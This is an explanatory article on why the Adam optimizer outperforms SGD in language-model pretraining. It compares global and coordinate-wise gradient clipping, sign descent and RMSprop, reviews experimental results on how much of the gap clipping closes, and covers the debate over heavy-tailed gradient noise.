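# Why Adam outperforms SGD on language models, and whether gradient clipping closes the gap

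## How SGD, clipping and Adam turn a gradient into a step

A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of a word) that might come next in a text. Its predictions depend on its parameters, which are millions or billions of numbers that training changes in many small steps until the model predicts real text well. An optimizer is the rule that computes each step. The oldest one still in wide use is stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which goes back to Robbins and Monro in 1951. People who train language models almost always use a newer one, Adam, or a relative of it, because SGD usually produces a much worse language model. One simple remedy is to "clip" gradients that are too large before SGD uses them. But "clipping" can mean either of two operations that change a step in quite different ways, and much of the dispute about why Adam outperforms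 SGD depends on that difference.

### Loss, perplexity and the gradient

During training, the model predicts the next token at every position in a text. If it gives probability p to the token that actually comes next, the loss at that position is −log p, where log is the natural logarithm. This loss is 0 when p = 1, 0.69 when p = 0.5, and 4.6 when p = 0.01. The model's overall loss is the average over all positions.

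Researchers often report perplexity instead, which is the exponential of that average. It is an effective number of choices. The textbook chapter *N-gram Language Models* gives the example of a language with three words, red, green and blue. A model that gives each word probability 1/3 has a perplexity of 3 on any text. A model that gives red 0.8 and the other two words 0.1 each has a perplexity of about 1.89 on a text of four reds and a blue. Three words are still possible at each point, but red has most of the probability. Lower perplexity is better. A fixed difference in loss corresponds to a fixed ratio in perplexity, so lowering the loss by 0.1 lowers perplexity by about 10%. Two perplexities are comparable only if the models share a vocabulary.

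The gradient g has one entry per parameter. Entry gᵢ is the rate at which the loss changes as parameter i increases and the others stay fixed. If gᵢ is positive, a very small decrease in parameter i lowers the loss, and if gᵢ is negative, a very small increase does. The gradient alone doesn't determine how large a change is safe.

An exact gradient would take a pass through all the training text. In practice the optimizer works from a mini-batch, a random sample of B sequences:

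g = (1/B) · Σ ∇ℓ(w; x), summed over the sequences x in the batch

where w stands for the parameters, ℓ for the loss and ∇ℓ for its gradient. A batch of 256 sequences of 2,048 tokens holds 524,288 tokens, and all of them together yield one step. The estimate is right on average but noisy. The noise shrinks like 1/√B as the batch grows, at least if its variance is finite, which researchers who study heavy-tailed noise doubt.

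### SGD and momentum

Plain SGD subtracts a multiple of the gradient from the parameters:

w ← w − η g

The arrow means "becomes", and η is the learning rate, which the researcher chooses and usually lowers towards the end of training. *Overview of mini-batch gradient descent*, a set of lecture slides by Hinton, Srivastava and Swersky, uses a picture of a ravine to explain why the choice is difficult. The gradient is large across the ravine, where the parameters should move only a little, and small along its floor, where they should move far. A high learning rate makes the parameters swing from wall to wall, in the worst case further each time, while a low one makes them move slowly along the floor.

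Momentum helps with this. It replaces the gradient by a running average m:

m ← β m + (1 − β) g
w ← w − η m

With the usual β = 0.9 the average reaches back over roughly the last ten gradients. Entries that keep changing sign cancel out, and entries that keep pointing the same way survive. From here on SGD means SGD with momentum. (Some authors, Hinton and colleagues among them, add each new gradient in full instead of multiplying it by 1 − β. Under a steady gradient their m grows ten times as large for β = 0.9, so a learning rate of 0.1 in their convention does the work of 1.0 in this one. It is an easy thing to miss when comparing papers.)

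Now take a model with just three parameters and the gradient

g = (10, 0.1, 0.01)

and leave momentum aside for the moment. SGD with η = 0.01 lowers the parameters by 0.1, 0.001 and 0.0001. The moves stand in the ratio 1000:10:1, like the gradient, and no choice of η alters that.

### Global clipping and normalized SGD

The standard form of clipping comes from Pascanu, Mikolov and Bengio (2012), in *On the difficulty of training Recurrent Neural Networks*. A recurrent network reads a sequence one item at a time, and its gradient is a sum of terms that each contain a long product of matrices, one for every time step. Such products can grow exponentially, and then the gradient "explodes". Pascanu and his co-authors pictured the loss surface in these places as a valley with one steep wall. A full-length step from the wall throws the parameters far out of the valley, while a short step in the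 same direction puts them back on the smooth ground next to it. So they shortened any gradient longer than a threshold τ:

clip(g) = min(1, τ/‖g‖) · g

Here ‖g‖ is the length of the gradient, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. In the example it is 10.0005, almost all of it due to the first entry. Global clipping to length 1 gives approximately (1, 0.01, 0.001). Every entry shrinks by the same factor, so the ratio is still 1000:10:1. Pascanu and colleagues note that clipping can be seen as adapting the learning rate to the length of the gradient. In this view, global clipping is SGD with a learning rate that drops when the gradient is long but is the same for all parameters at any one step.

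Normalized SGD goes further than clipping and rescales every gradient to length 1, replacing g with g/‖g‖. If the threshold τ is so low that clipping occurs at every step, the clipped gradient is always τ g/‖g‖ and the step is ητ g/‖g‖, which is normalized SGD with learning rate ητ. Only the product ητ then matters, so halving τ and doubling η changes nothing. If no gradient ever reaches the threshold, clipped SGD is the same as plain SGD. At thresholds in between, clipping shortens gradients longer than τ to length τ and leaves the rest unchanged.

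With momentum, clipping can also change the direction of the step somewhat. Clipping normally comes before the averaging, so a batch with a huge gradient counts for less in the average. But clipping still scales every parameter's gradient in a batch by the same factor. If the third parameter's gradient is a thousandth of the first's in every batch, it is still a thousandth in any average of clipped gradients.

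### Coordinate-wise clipping and the sign

Coordinate-wise clipping applies a cap to each entry separately. In the notation of Zhang, Karimireddy and colleagues (2019), in *Why are Adaptive Methods Good for Attention Models?*, entry i becomes

min(1, τᵢ/|gᵢ|) · gᵢ

where each parameter may have its own threshold τᵢ. With a cap of 0.05 for all three, the example gradient turns into (0.05, 0.05, 0.01). The first entry has lost 99.5% of its size, the second half, the third nothing.

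Entry-by-entry clipping is older than global clipping. Mikolov used it in his doctoral thesis, but he capped the contributions of single time steps before they were added up to form the gradient. Capping at that stage can reverse an entry's sign. For example, contributions of 10, −1 and −1 sum to 8, but with a cap of 1 they sum to −1. Pascanu and his co-authors said they rescaled the whole vector because the step then always goes downhill on the current mini-batch. The entry-by-entry version in this comparison caps the finished gradient, so no entry changes sign and the step still goes downhill.

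As the cap falls, more entries hit it. Kunstner, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Noise Is Not the Main Factor Behind the Gap*, note where this ends: once every entry exceeds the threshold, coordinate-wise clipping is the same as taking the sign. A cap of 0.005 turns the example into 0.005 · (1, 1, 1). Sign descent does this outright:

w ← w − η sign(g)

where sign(g) replaces each entry by 1, −1 or, if it is exactly zero, 0. Signum is the version with momentum, and takes the sign of the running average:

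m ← β m + (1 − β) g
w ← w − η sign(m)

Bernstein, Wang and colleagues (2018) named the sign methods signSGD and Signum in *signSGD*. Their practical motive was to reduce communication when many machines train one model together and have to exchange gradients, since each sign takes only one bit.

The order of operations matters here too. Kunstner and colleagues take the sign of each gradient and then accumulate the signs, whereas Signum accumulates the gradients and then takes the sign. *In Search of Adam's Secret Sauce* (Orvieto and Gower, 2025) applies global clipping before momentum but coordinate-wise clipping after it, so its coordinate-wise clipping is a softened Signum.

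The table shows what each operation makes of the example. The last column gives the angle between the result and the original gradient.

| Operation on (10, 0.1, 0.01) | Result | Ratio of entries | Angle to the gradient |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (SGD) | (10, 0.1, 0.01) | 1000:10:1 | 0° |
| Global clipping to length 1 | (1, 0.01, 0.001) | 1000:10:1 | 0° |
| Coordinate-wise clipping at 0.05 | (0.05, 0.05, 0.01) | 5:5:1 | 45° |
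| Sign | (1, 1, 1) | 1:1:1 | 54° |

Global clipping and normalization change only the length of a step, while the coordinate-wise operations also change its direction, which no learning rate or global threshold can do. Suppose the third parameter needs to move by 0.001. Sign descent with η = 0.001 does this, and moves the other two parameters by 0.001 as well. SGD needs η = 0.1 to move the third parameter that far, and this moves the first parameter by 1. Global clipping or normalization would shorten both moves by the same factor.

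How far the sign turns a step depends on how evenly the gradient spreads over the parameters. Bernstein and colleagues measure this with a quantity they call density,

φ(g) = (Σ|gᵢ|)² / (d · ‖g‖²)

where d is the number of parameters. It is 1 if all entries have the same size and 1/d if only one is not zero. It also happens to be the squared cosine of the angle between g and its sign. The example has a density of 0.34, close to the minimum of 1/3. In a model with a billion parameters the minimum is a billionth, and a sign step could be nearly at right angles to the gradient while still going downhill.

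The turn may or may not improve the step. A gradient entry may be small because the parameter has been neglected, or because the parameter hardly affects the loss. It may also be mostly noise. Bernstein and colleagues show that the chance of getting the sign of entry i wrong is at most σᵢ/|gᵢ|, where σᵢ is the standard deviation of the noise in that entry. With σ = 0.005 for all three parameters, the chance is at most 1 in 2,000 for the first and 1 in 2 for the third, yet both get steps of the same size. Bernstein and colleagues also warn that sign descent can take large steps in steeply curved directions where the gradient is small.

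### RMSprop and Adam

Adam grew out of attempts to make sign-based updates work with mini-batches. An older method, rprop, used only the sign of each gradient entry, and gave each parameter its own step size, which grew when successive signs agreed and shrank when they disagreed. Hinton and colleagues explain why this fails with mini-batches. If a parameter's gradient is +0.1 on nine mini-batches and −0.9 on the tenth, the gradients sum to zero, so the parameter should stay about where it is. Sign steps of equal size would instead move it nine steps one way and one step back.

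The trouble is that taking the sign amounts to dividing each gradient by its own size, which is a different number for every batch. RMSprop, which the slides credit to unpublished work by Tijmen Tieleman, divides by a number that changes slowly:

v ← β₂ v + (1 − β₂) g²
w ← w − η g / (√v + ε)

All operations here apply to each entry separately. v is a running average of the squared gradient, so √v is the typical size of a parameter's recent gradients, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. For the ten batches, the mean square is 0.09 and its root is 0.3. If v stays at 0.09, dividing by √v turns each of the nine small gradients into 1/3 and the large one into −3, so the total is again zero.

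Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, set out to combine RMSprop with AdaGrad, an earlier method that divides by the root of the sum of all past squared gradients and copes well with gradients that are mostly zero. Adam keeps two running averages, one of the gradient and one of its square:

m ← β₁ m + (1 − β₁) g
v ← β₂ v + (1 − β₂) g²
m̂ = m / (1 − β₁ᵗ), v̂ = v / (1 − β₂ᵗ)
w ← w − η m̂ / (√v̂ + ε)

The third line is the bias correction. Both averages start at zero, which makes them too small in the first steps, so Adam divides each by 1 − βᵗ, where t is the step number. Kingma and Ba suggested η = 0.001, β₁ = 0.9, β₂ = 0.999 and ε = 10⁻⁸. For language models, β₂ = 0.95 is now more common. The usual variant, AdamW, also shrinks all parameters slightly at each step, independently of the gradient.

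Set β₁, β₂ and ε to zero and the averages have no memory: m̂ = g and v̂ = g². The step is then

η g / √(g²) = η g / |g| = η sign(g)

which is sign descent. The first step of ordinary Adam is the same thing, apart from ε, because at t = 1 the bias correction turns m back into g and v back into g². For the example gradient it is η · (1, 1, 1).

After that the two part ways, and how far depends on how steady a parameter's gradients are. Balles and Hennig, in *Dissecting Adam* (2017), separate the step into a direction, which comes from the sign, and a size, which comes from the relative variance of the gradient. The algebra is short. If both averages use the same β, then v̂ equals m̂² + s², where s² is the variance of the recent gradients, and apart from ε the step is

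η sign(m̂) / √(1 + s²/m̂²)

Adam is a sign method that takes smaller steps for parameters whose gradients are inconsistent. If a parameter's gradient never changes, Adam moves it by the full η, however small the gradient is. If the spread s is as large as the mean, Adam moves it by 0.71η, and if the spread is ten times the mean, by 0.1η. Signum would move it by η in all three cases.

### What happens when gradients change scale

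If every gradient from the start of training is multiplied by a constant c, SGD's steps become c times as long. In Adam, as Kingma and Ba point out, m̂ grows by a factor of c and v̂ by c², so c cancels when m̂ is divided by the square root of v̂. The ε in the denominator makes the cancellation slightly inexact, but this matters only for parameters whose gradients are about as small as ε.

The constant has to apply to the whole gradient history, though. Suppose a parameter's gradient has long been 1 and jumps to 100 for a single batch. With Kingma and Ba's settings, m becomes 10.9 and √v about 3.3, so the step is 3.3 times its normal size. With β₂ = 0.95, v reacts faster, and the step is about half its normal size. SGD with the same momentum would take a step 10.9 times its normal size.

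Multiplying all gradients by a common factor doesn't change normalized SGD's steps either, since ‖g‖ scales with g, so this property does not distinguish Adam from SGD with heavy global clipping. But Adam also cancels factors that differ between parameters. If the first parameter's gradients were multiplied by 0.1, the second's by 10 and the third's by 100, turning (10, 0.1, 0.01) into (1, 1, 1), Adam's steps would hardly change. Normalized SGD would go from moving almost only the first parameter to moving all three equally.

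For this reason, the learning rates of the two methods are hard to compare directly. *Revisiting the Adam-SGD Gap in LLM Pre-Training* (Glentis, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines an effective learning rate, the number by which an optimizer multiplies a parameter's momentum to get its step. This is η for every parameter in SGD, while in Adam it is η/(√v + ε), which varies by parameter. If the example gradient stays constant and η is 0.001, Adam's effective learning rates are 0.0001, 0.01 and 0.1. For the third parameter, Adam with a learning rate of 0.001 therefore takes the same step as SGD with a learning rate of 0.1.

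## How much of the gap global clipping closes

Global clipping doesn't change the relative sizes of the gradient's components. If Adam's advantage comes from changing those relative sizes, SGD with global clipping should still end well behind Adam. Orvieto and Gower tested this in a study where they trained over 1,300 language models. Their main experiment used a 160-million-parameter model and 3.2 billion training tokens from SlimPajama, a public collection of mostly web text. Each batch held 256 sequences of 2,048 tokens, so training took about 6,100 steps. They used 582 runs to tune the methods, and report averages over three random seeds.

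The first column of numbers gives their perplexities on text the model had not trained on. The loss is the logarithm of the perplexity. The last two columns are scaled so that SGD without clipping is 0% and Adam is 100%.

| Method | Perplexity | Loss | Gap closed, in perplexity | Gap closed, in loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adam | 21.86 | 3.085 | 100% | 100% |
| Signum | 23.23 | 3.145 | 96% | 93% |
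| RMSprop | 27.04 | 3.297 | 84% | 76% |
| SGD, coordinate-wise clipping | 33.40 | 3.509 | 64% | 53% |
| SignSGD (no momentum) | 36.78 | 3.605 | 53% | 42% |
| SGD, global clipping | 37.76 | 3.631 | 50% | 39% |
| SGD, no clipping | 53.62 | 3.982 | 0% | 0% |

So global clipping closes half of the gap or about two fifths of it, depending on the scale:

(53.62 − 37.76) / (53.62 − 21.86) = 15.86 / 31.76 = 50%
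(3.982 − 3.631) / (3.982 − 3.085) = 0.351 / 0.897 = 39%

### Perplexity, loss and training time

The two percentages differ because equal drops in loss correspond to equal ratios in perplexity. Global clipping lowers SGD's perplexity by 15.86 points, and Adam's is another 15.90 points lower. These reductions are almost the same in points, but the first is 30% and the second is 42%, so the second is a larger drop in loss. A method would have to reach a perplexity of 34.2 to close half of the gap in loss. Coordinate-wise clipping gets slightly below that, but global clipping doesn't reach it.

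Perplexity makes early progress look large. A model that spreads its probability evenly over a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has a perplexity of 50,000. If training lowers this to 1,000, the model is still very bad, but it has closed 98% of the gap to Adam's 21.86 in perplexity and only 51% in loss. Loss is probably the better scale for comparisons with a baseline as poor as unclipped SGD, and it is also the quantity that training minimizes.

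Neither scale measures how much longer a practitioner would have to train with the worse optimizer to reach the same loss. Orvieto and Gower put Signum's slowdown at 25%, meaning Adam reaches the same loss with about three quarters of Signum's training budget, so Signum needs about a third more than Adam. This is a lot for a method that closes 96% of the gap in perplexity. The loss falls slowly late in training, so even a difference of 0.06 takes many tokens to make up.

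In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) measured speed mainly by the number of tokens needed to reach a given loss. They found that the best newer optimizers were at most 1.4 times as fast as a well-tuned AdamW, and only about 1.1 times as fast on a model with 1.2 billion parameters. Adam's lead over Signum is therefore about as large as the newer optimizers' lead over Adam. SGD with global clipping trails Adam by 0.55 in loss, nine times as much as Signum does. We can't calculate from the final losses how many extra tokens SGD would need to close that gap, because the answer depends on how its loss would go on falling.

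Some papers report the difference in loss as a percentage of Adam's loss, which is not the same as the share of the gap closed. On that scale, unclipped SGD is 29% worse than Adam in Orvieto and Gower's experiment, and SGD with global clipping is 18% worse. Glentis and colleagues also report their results this way. They reduced the difference from 57.47% to 2.26% on a model with 7 billion parameters by using a finer kind of clipping.

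### What the clipping results measure

Orvieto and Gower also used global clipping in the coordinate-wise clipping runs, so the 64% is the combined effect of both. Adding coordinate-wise clipping to global clipping lowered perplexity from 37.76 to 33.40, which is 14% of the original gap whether measured in perplexity or in loss.

Coordinate-wise clipping can also do better than 33.40. Orvieto and Gower capped the momentum, so with low enough caps their method becomes Signum, which reached 23.23. A search over all caps and learning rates would therefore have reached about 23 or better, so their search can't have come close to the Signum limit. Their result applies to moderate caps, which shrink the largest entries and leave many others unchanged.

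Global clipping doesn't rebalance the parameters, so it most likely helps by keeping training stable. In *Is your batch size the problem?*, Srećković, Geiping and Orvieto (2025) trained a model of the same size on the same dataset and found that SGD diverged at large batch sizes unless they clipped the gradient. Clipping also took effect more often at large batch sizes than at small ones. A single gradient that is far too large can undo much of the training. Clipping limits the size of that step, so SGD can keep a higher learning rate. Without clipping, the only protection is a lower rate, which slows all the other steps too.

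Srećković and colleagues nevertheless write that global clipping doesn't help much in large-batch training. This is compatible with Orvieto and Gower's 50% figure, because clipping can save a run that would otherwise fail and still leave it far behind Adam. The improvement looks larger when the unclipped runs did worse.

Adam hardly needs global clipping. Orvieto and Gower found that removing clipping made Adam only slightly worse, whereas it raised SGD's perplexity by almost 16 points. Adam's division by √v already limits how far one unusually large gradient can move a parameter, so clipping helps it less.

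### What a fair comparison requires

All these percentages are measured from the result for unclipped SGD, which is the least certain number in the table because it varied widely between seeds. Global clipping closed 50% of the gap in perplexity, but it would have closed 41% if the unclipped average had been five points lower, at 48.62, and 57% if it had been five points higher. The remaining difference of 15.9 points between clipped SGD and Adam is more reliable because it doesn't depend on the unclipped result.

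Poor tuning can distort the comparison much more than chance does. If careless tuning had left unclipped SGD at a perplexity of 100, the gap to Adam would have been 78 points instead of 32, and global clipping would appear to close 80% of it, even though Adam and clipped SGD would be exactly as good as before. A weak SGD baseline therefore exaggerates the gap, and it also exaggerates the benefit of clipping if the clipped runs are better tuned.

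Wen and colleagues documented the same problem in comparisons where AdamW was the baseline. Several papers on new optimizers had used AdamW with settings taken from GPT-3, an earlier language model. Tuning only the learning rate made AdamW up to twice as fast on a model with 100 million parameters. Wen and colleagues conclude that many of the published twofold speedups reflected a weak baseline. They also warn against giving every optimizer the same settings. Lion, an optimizer that uses signs much as Signum does, worked best with a weight decay (the slight shrinking of all parameters at each step) of about 0.6, compared with about 0.1 for AdamW.

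The mismatch between SGD and Adam is far larger. In one set of runs, Srećković and colleagues tried learning rates of 0.25, 0.5 and 1 for SGD and 0.001, 0.002 and 0.004 for Adam, based on earlier, wider searches. A typical learning rate for Adam would be hundreds of times too small for SGD.

Momentum also needs tuning, and a comparison that fixes β at the usual 0.9 may put SGD at a disadvantage. Srećković and colleagues compared SGD without momentum to SGD with β = 0.9, 0.95 and 0.98, and found that momentum became crucial as the batch size grew. In their later runs they used β = 0.98, which averages over roughly the last 50 gradients.

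The effect of clipping also depends on whether it comes before or after the momentum averaging. Suppose gradients normally have length 1, one batch produces a gradient of length 100, and β is 0.9. If the optimizer clips gradients to length 1 before averaging, the outlier enters the momentum with length 0.1, like any other gradient. If it clips after averaging and stores the unclipped momentum, the outlier enters with length 10, and its contribution takes 22 steps to shrink below 1. During most of that time, each step has the permitted length but points largely in the direction of that one batch. Orvieto and Gower apply global clipping before the momentum, as do Srećković and colleagues. Results from experiments that use the other order may differ from theirs.

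Finally, the methods have to train on the same number of tokens, and researchers should compare them at the end of training. Wen and colleagues observed that the loss curves of two optimizers can cross several times while the learning rate is falling, so a ranking taken halfway may change by the end. Both studies of SGD use the same number of tokens for each method. Orvieto and Gower use 20 tokens per parameter, which is the common "Chinchilla" rule of thumb for how much text to train a model of a given size on.

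### How SGD dropped out of the comparisons

Researchers have only recently taken this much care with SGD. For years they considered it settled that SGD doesn't work on Transformers, the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models. Srećković and colleagues mention reports that Transformer language models are "untrainable with SGD", citing *On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture* (Xiong, Yang and colleagues, 2020).

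Xiong and colleagues reported a milder result. They trained a translation model on IWSLT14, a small German-to-English dataset, and scored it by BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations on a scale from 0 to 100. SGD did significantly worse than Adam, but its score stayed just above zero only when they left out warm-up, the early phase in which the learning rate rises gradually to its maximum. Adam also needed warm-up, scoring 8.45 without it and about 34 with it. For SGD they tried only two maximum learning rates, 0.001 and 0.005. The experiments differ too much for a direct comparison, but Srećković and colleagues used rates at least 50 times as high, so SGD may have been learning far too slowly in the 2020 experiments.

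Later work on the same translation task narrowed the gap by changing the model. *GradInit* (2021) introduced a method for choosing the scale of the initial parameters, which brought SGD close to Adam without warm-up or clipping. In *Signal Propagation in Transformers* (2022), SGD trained a standard Transformer to a BLEU score of 31.36. The score rose to 32.79 after the researchers removed the normalization layers and scaled down what each remaining layer adds to its input. Adjusting the softmax function as well brought it to 35.69, and in some cases SGD did better than Adam. These are small translation models, so the results don't carry over directly to general language models, but they suggest that part of SGD's poor reputation came from the architecture and its initialization.

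The large optimizer benchmarks of 2025 are the best-resourced comparisons, but they left out SGD, so they contain no evidence on how far a well-tuned SGD trails Adam. Wen and colleagues tested eleven other optimizers on models with 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters, adjusting each optimizer's settings one at a time until no change helped. Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi (2025), in *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining*, trained 2,900 models using roughly 30,000 GPU hours. They included Signum but not SGD, and note that SGD and AdamW often perform similarly on images while the situation in language modeling "differs dramatically". The omission is reasonable for someone choosing an optimizer for a large model, since a method that trails Adam by half a unit of loss isn't a candidate.

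The percentages for clipping therefore depend heavily on Orvieto and Gower, who ran SGD only in their main experiment. They used only Adam when they varied the batch size, and only Adam and Signum when they switched to FineWeb, another collection of web text, or to sequences of 512 tokens. The 50% and 39% were measured with one model size, one dataset and one batch size. The batch size is the most serious limit, because Srećković and colleagues found that the gap itself shrinks as batches get smaller, until SGD performs about as well as Adam.

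## Heavy-tailed gradient noise and the case for clipping

The improvement that global clipping brings suggests that unusually long gradients do real damage to SGD. Zhang and colleagues built a general explanation of the gap on this idea. Their argument has four steps:

1. On language tasks the noise in the gradient is heavy-tailed, which means that very large errors are far more common than under a normal distribution.
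2. SGD fails under such noise.
3. Clipping repairs the failure.
4. Adam's step resembles a clipped step, so Adam avoids the failure too.

### The definition of heavy tails

The noise in a mini-batch gradient g is its difference from the exact gradient ∇f. Zhang and colleagues assume that for some α above 1 and at most 2, and for some finite σ,

E[‖g − ∇f‖^α] ≤ σ^α

where E stands for the average over all possible mini-batches. This is the bounded α-moment. With α = 2 it means that the noise has a finite variance, the usual assumption in the theory of SGD. Zhang and colleagues call the noise heavy-tailed if α is less than 2.

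Suppose the length of the noise exceeds t with probability 1/t^1.5, for every t above 1. Then one batch in a thousand has noise longer than 100, and one in a million has noise longer than 10,000. The average of the length raised to the power 1.4 is 15, so the bound holds for α = 1.4, but the average of the squared length is infinite. Larger batches also help less than usual, because the noise in an average of B such gradients shrinks like 1/B^(1/3) instead of 1/√B. Halving it therefore takes a batch eight times as large, rather than four.

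A dataset is finite, so the variance of real gradient noise can't be infinite. Zhang and colleagues grant this, but say that the variance may still be too large to be useful in practice and that their analysis also applies in that case.

### SGD under infinite variance

The proof that SGD fails takes a few lines. Take a model with one parameter x and the loss f(x) = x²/2. The exact gradient is x and the minimum is at 0. The mini-batch gradient is x + ξ, where the noise ξ is zero on average but has infinite variance. One step of SGD without momentum gives

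x_new = x − η(x + ξ) = (1 − η)x − ηξ

and squaring and averaging gives

E[x_new²] = (1 − η)² E[x²] − 2η(1 − η) E[x] E[ξ] + η² E[ξ²]

The first term can't be negative, the middle term is zero because E[ξ] is zero, and the last is infinite for any η above zero. So the expected loss is infinite after every step, even if SGD starts at the minimum. No learning rate schedule that is independent of the gradients prevents this.

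A typical run can still have a small loss when the average loss is infinite. If ξ has the distribution from the example above, with a random sign, one step from x = 0 with η = 0.01 leaves the loss below 0.00013 in half of all runs. The loss is above 5,000 in one run in a million, and above 50 million in one run in a billion. Noise that is 100 times larger makes the loss 10,000 times larger but is only 1,000 times less likely, so the rarer, larger losses contribute more to the average.

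Fatkhullin, Hübler and Lan (2025), in *Can SGD Handle Heavy-Tailed Noise?*, call the x²/2 example "fairly artificial" for this reason. They average a lower power of the loss, loss^(α/2), and this average stays finite. With α = 1.4, it is about 0.015 after the step above. By this measure, plain SGD converges on strongly convex problems (those with a bowl-shaped loss), and no method that uses only mini-batch gradients has a better convergence rate.

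For non-convex losses, such as those of neural networks, Fatkhullin and colleagues did find that SGD has a disadvantage. With α = 1.5, SGD needs 64 times as many steps in the worst case to halve the length of the exact gradient, while clipping or normalization needs 32 times as many. Under ordinary noise, both need 16 times as many. SGD is also less reliable. To make a bad outcome ten times rarer, it needs 100 times as many samples in the worst case, whereas the number for normalized methods grows only with a power of the logarithm of the inverse failure probability. Momentum doesn't seem to remove the disadvantage. Yamada, Sato and Iiduka (2026), in *Vanilla SGD with Momentum Survives Heavy-Tailed Noise*, proved that SGD with momentum converges without clipping, but at slower rates than the clipped and normalized versions. The theory therefore supports the claim that SGD can be slower and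 less predictable, but not that it fails.

### How clipping trades variance for bias

Clipping limits how far one gradient can move the parameters, but it can also distort the average gradient. For example, if a parameter's gradient is −1 on 99 batches out of 100 and +199 on the remaining one, the true average is +1. Capping the gradient's magnitude at 10 changes the average to −0.89, so SGD moves in the wrong direction on average. This error, called bias, arises when the large gradients mostly have the same sign.

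Zhang and colleagues bound both effects. If E[‖g‖^α] is at most G^α, and ĝ is the gradient after global clipping at threshold τ, then

E[‖ĝ‖²] ≤ G^α · τ^(2−α)
‖E[ĝ] − ∇f‖ ≤ G^α / τ^(α−1)

The first bound follows from factoring ‖ĝ‖² as ‖ĝ‖^α · ‖ĝ‖^(2−α). The average of the first factor is at most G^α, and the second factor is at most τ^(2−α) because no clipped gradient is longer than τ. The second bound holds because clipping changes only gradients longer than τ, and for these ‖g‖ is at most ‖g‖^α / τ^(α−1).

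With α = 1.5, G = 1 and a threshold of 100, the second moment E[‖ĝ‖²] is at most 10 and the bias is at most 0.1. Raising the threshold to 10,000 lowers the bound on the bias to 0.01 but raises the bound on the second moment to 100. Without clipping, the bias would be zero and the second moment could be infinite.

The best threshold depends on how long training lasts. In their proof for strongly convex problems, Zhang and colleagues let the threshold grow like k^(1/α) with the step number k, while the learning rate falls like 1/k. At α = 1.5 the squared bias then shrinks like k^(−2/3). The second moment grows like k^(1/3), but multiplied by the learning rate it also shrinks like k^(−2/3), so the two errors stay in balance. In general the error in the loss after k steps is at most proportional to

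k^(−2(α−1)/α)

which is k^(−2/3) at α = 1.5 and 1/k under ordinary noise. (The summary table in the paper omits the 2 in the exponent, but the theorems and proofs include it.) For nonconvex problems the bound is on the length of the exact gradient, averaged over K steps:

K^(−(α−1)/(3α−2))

This is K^(−0.2) at α = 1.5, compared with K^(−0.25) under ordinary noise.

Zhang and colleagues also proved that no algorithm with access to the loss only through noisy gradients can improve on either exponent. Their example for the strongly convex case shows why heavy tails make a problem hard for every method. The loss is (x − b)²/2, where b, the location of the minimum, is either 0.01 or 0.02. Almost every mini-batch gradient is exactly x, which contains no information about b. Very rarely the gradient is x − 312.5 instead, about 32 times in a million if b is 0.01 and 64 times in a million if b is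 0.02. These rare gradients look like outliers, but they are the only source of information about b, so an algorithm needs tens of thousands of gradients to tell the two cases apart.

### Measurements on BERT and ResNet-50

The argument needs measurements from real models, because infinite variance in a constructed example doesn't show that language models have it. Zhang and colleagues compared BERT, a Transformer that learns to fill in missing words, with ResNet-50, a network that classifies images. Researchers usually train BERT with Adam and ResNet-50 with SGD. Zhang and colleagues kept each model at its initial parameters and recorded the length of the gradient noise for every mini-batch in the data.

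For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the lengths of the noise vectors lay close to their mean, as they would for Gaussian (normally distributed) noise. For BERT on Wikipedia and books, they varied widely, and some were many times the mean. The estimated variance for ResNet-50 settled as the number of samples grew, but for BERT it had still not settled as the number approached ten million. BERT's noise became more concentrated during training, while ResNet-50's hardly changed. If heavy tails do cause the gap, most of their effect should therefore come early in training.

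The two models differ in both architecture and data, and Zhang and colleagues tried to separate the effects of each. They fed each type of network either Wikipedia text or random Gaussian inputs. Their "ResNet" for this test was a Transformer with the attention parts removed. Either text or attention was enough to produce heavy-tailed noise. The attention model had it with both inputs, while the network without attention had it on Wikipedia but had Gaussian noise on Gaussian inputs.

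### The dispute over measuring tails

The first claim of heavy-tailed gradient noise was about image models, for which SGD works well. In *A Tail-Index Analysis of Stochastic Gradient Noise in Deep Neural Networks*, Şimşekli, Sagun and Gürbüzbalaban (2019) trained fully connected and convolutional networks on small image datasets and found heavy tails in every configuration, with little change at larger batch sizes. They wanted to explain why SGD tends to end up in wide minima, and didn't compare it with Adam.

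Their method treats the entries of the noise vector as independent draws from one distribution and estimates α from how fast sums of entries grow with the number of entries. Sums of 100 independent Gaussian values are typically 10 times as large as single values, which corresponds to α = 2. If the sums are 21.5 times as large, α is 1.5, since 100^(1/1.5) is 21.5.

But the sums can also grow quickly without extreme batches. Suppose 100 parameters have Gaussian noise, with a standard deviation of 0.01 for 99 of them and 1 for the other. The noisiest parameter dominates the sum, which is about 96 times as large as a typical entry. The estimate of α is then about 1, as heavy a tail as the theory allows, although no parameter has heavy-tailed noise. Noise that always rises and falls together across parameters also makes the tail seem heavier than it is.

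Panigrahi, Goyal and colleagues (2019), in *Non-Gaussianity of Stochastic Gradient Noise*, objected to the assumptions that the entries of the noise vector are independent and that the noise follows an α-stable distribution (the kind that sums of heavy-tailed values approach, as sums of ordinary values approach the normal distribution). They instead projected the noise vectors of 1,000 mini-batches onto 1,000 random directions and ran standard tests for normality. On image models, the noise looked Gaussian throughout training with batches of 4,096 images. With 256 images it looked Gaussian only early on, and with 32 it never did. They doubt that even the noise at 32 is α-stable, because averages of α-stable noise remain α-stable, so the heavy tails should still have been there at 4,096.

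Two later papers traced the disagreement to what researchers had counted as one sample. *Adaptive Inertia* (2020) attributed it to different definitions of gradient noise, since the noise looked heavy-tailed only across parameters. *On the Overlooked Structure of Stochastic Gradients* (2022) measured both distributions in one model. The entries of a single gradient followed a power law, the typical heavy-tailed shape, in 81.8% of iterations. When a single parameter was tracked over many iterations, its gradient was Gaussian in 66.8% of cases and never followed a power law.

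The argument for clipping is about occasional bad batches, so only variation between batches is relevant to it. Zhang and colleagues measured this variation for BERT by taking one length per mini-batch, so the objection to pooling entries doesn't apply to their BERT histograms. They also checked AlexNet, an older image network, both ways, and found that the lengths looked Gaussian across batches while the entries within a single batch looked heavy-tailed.

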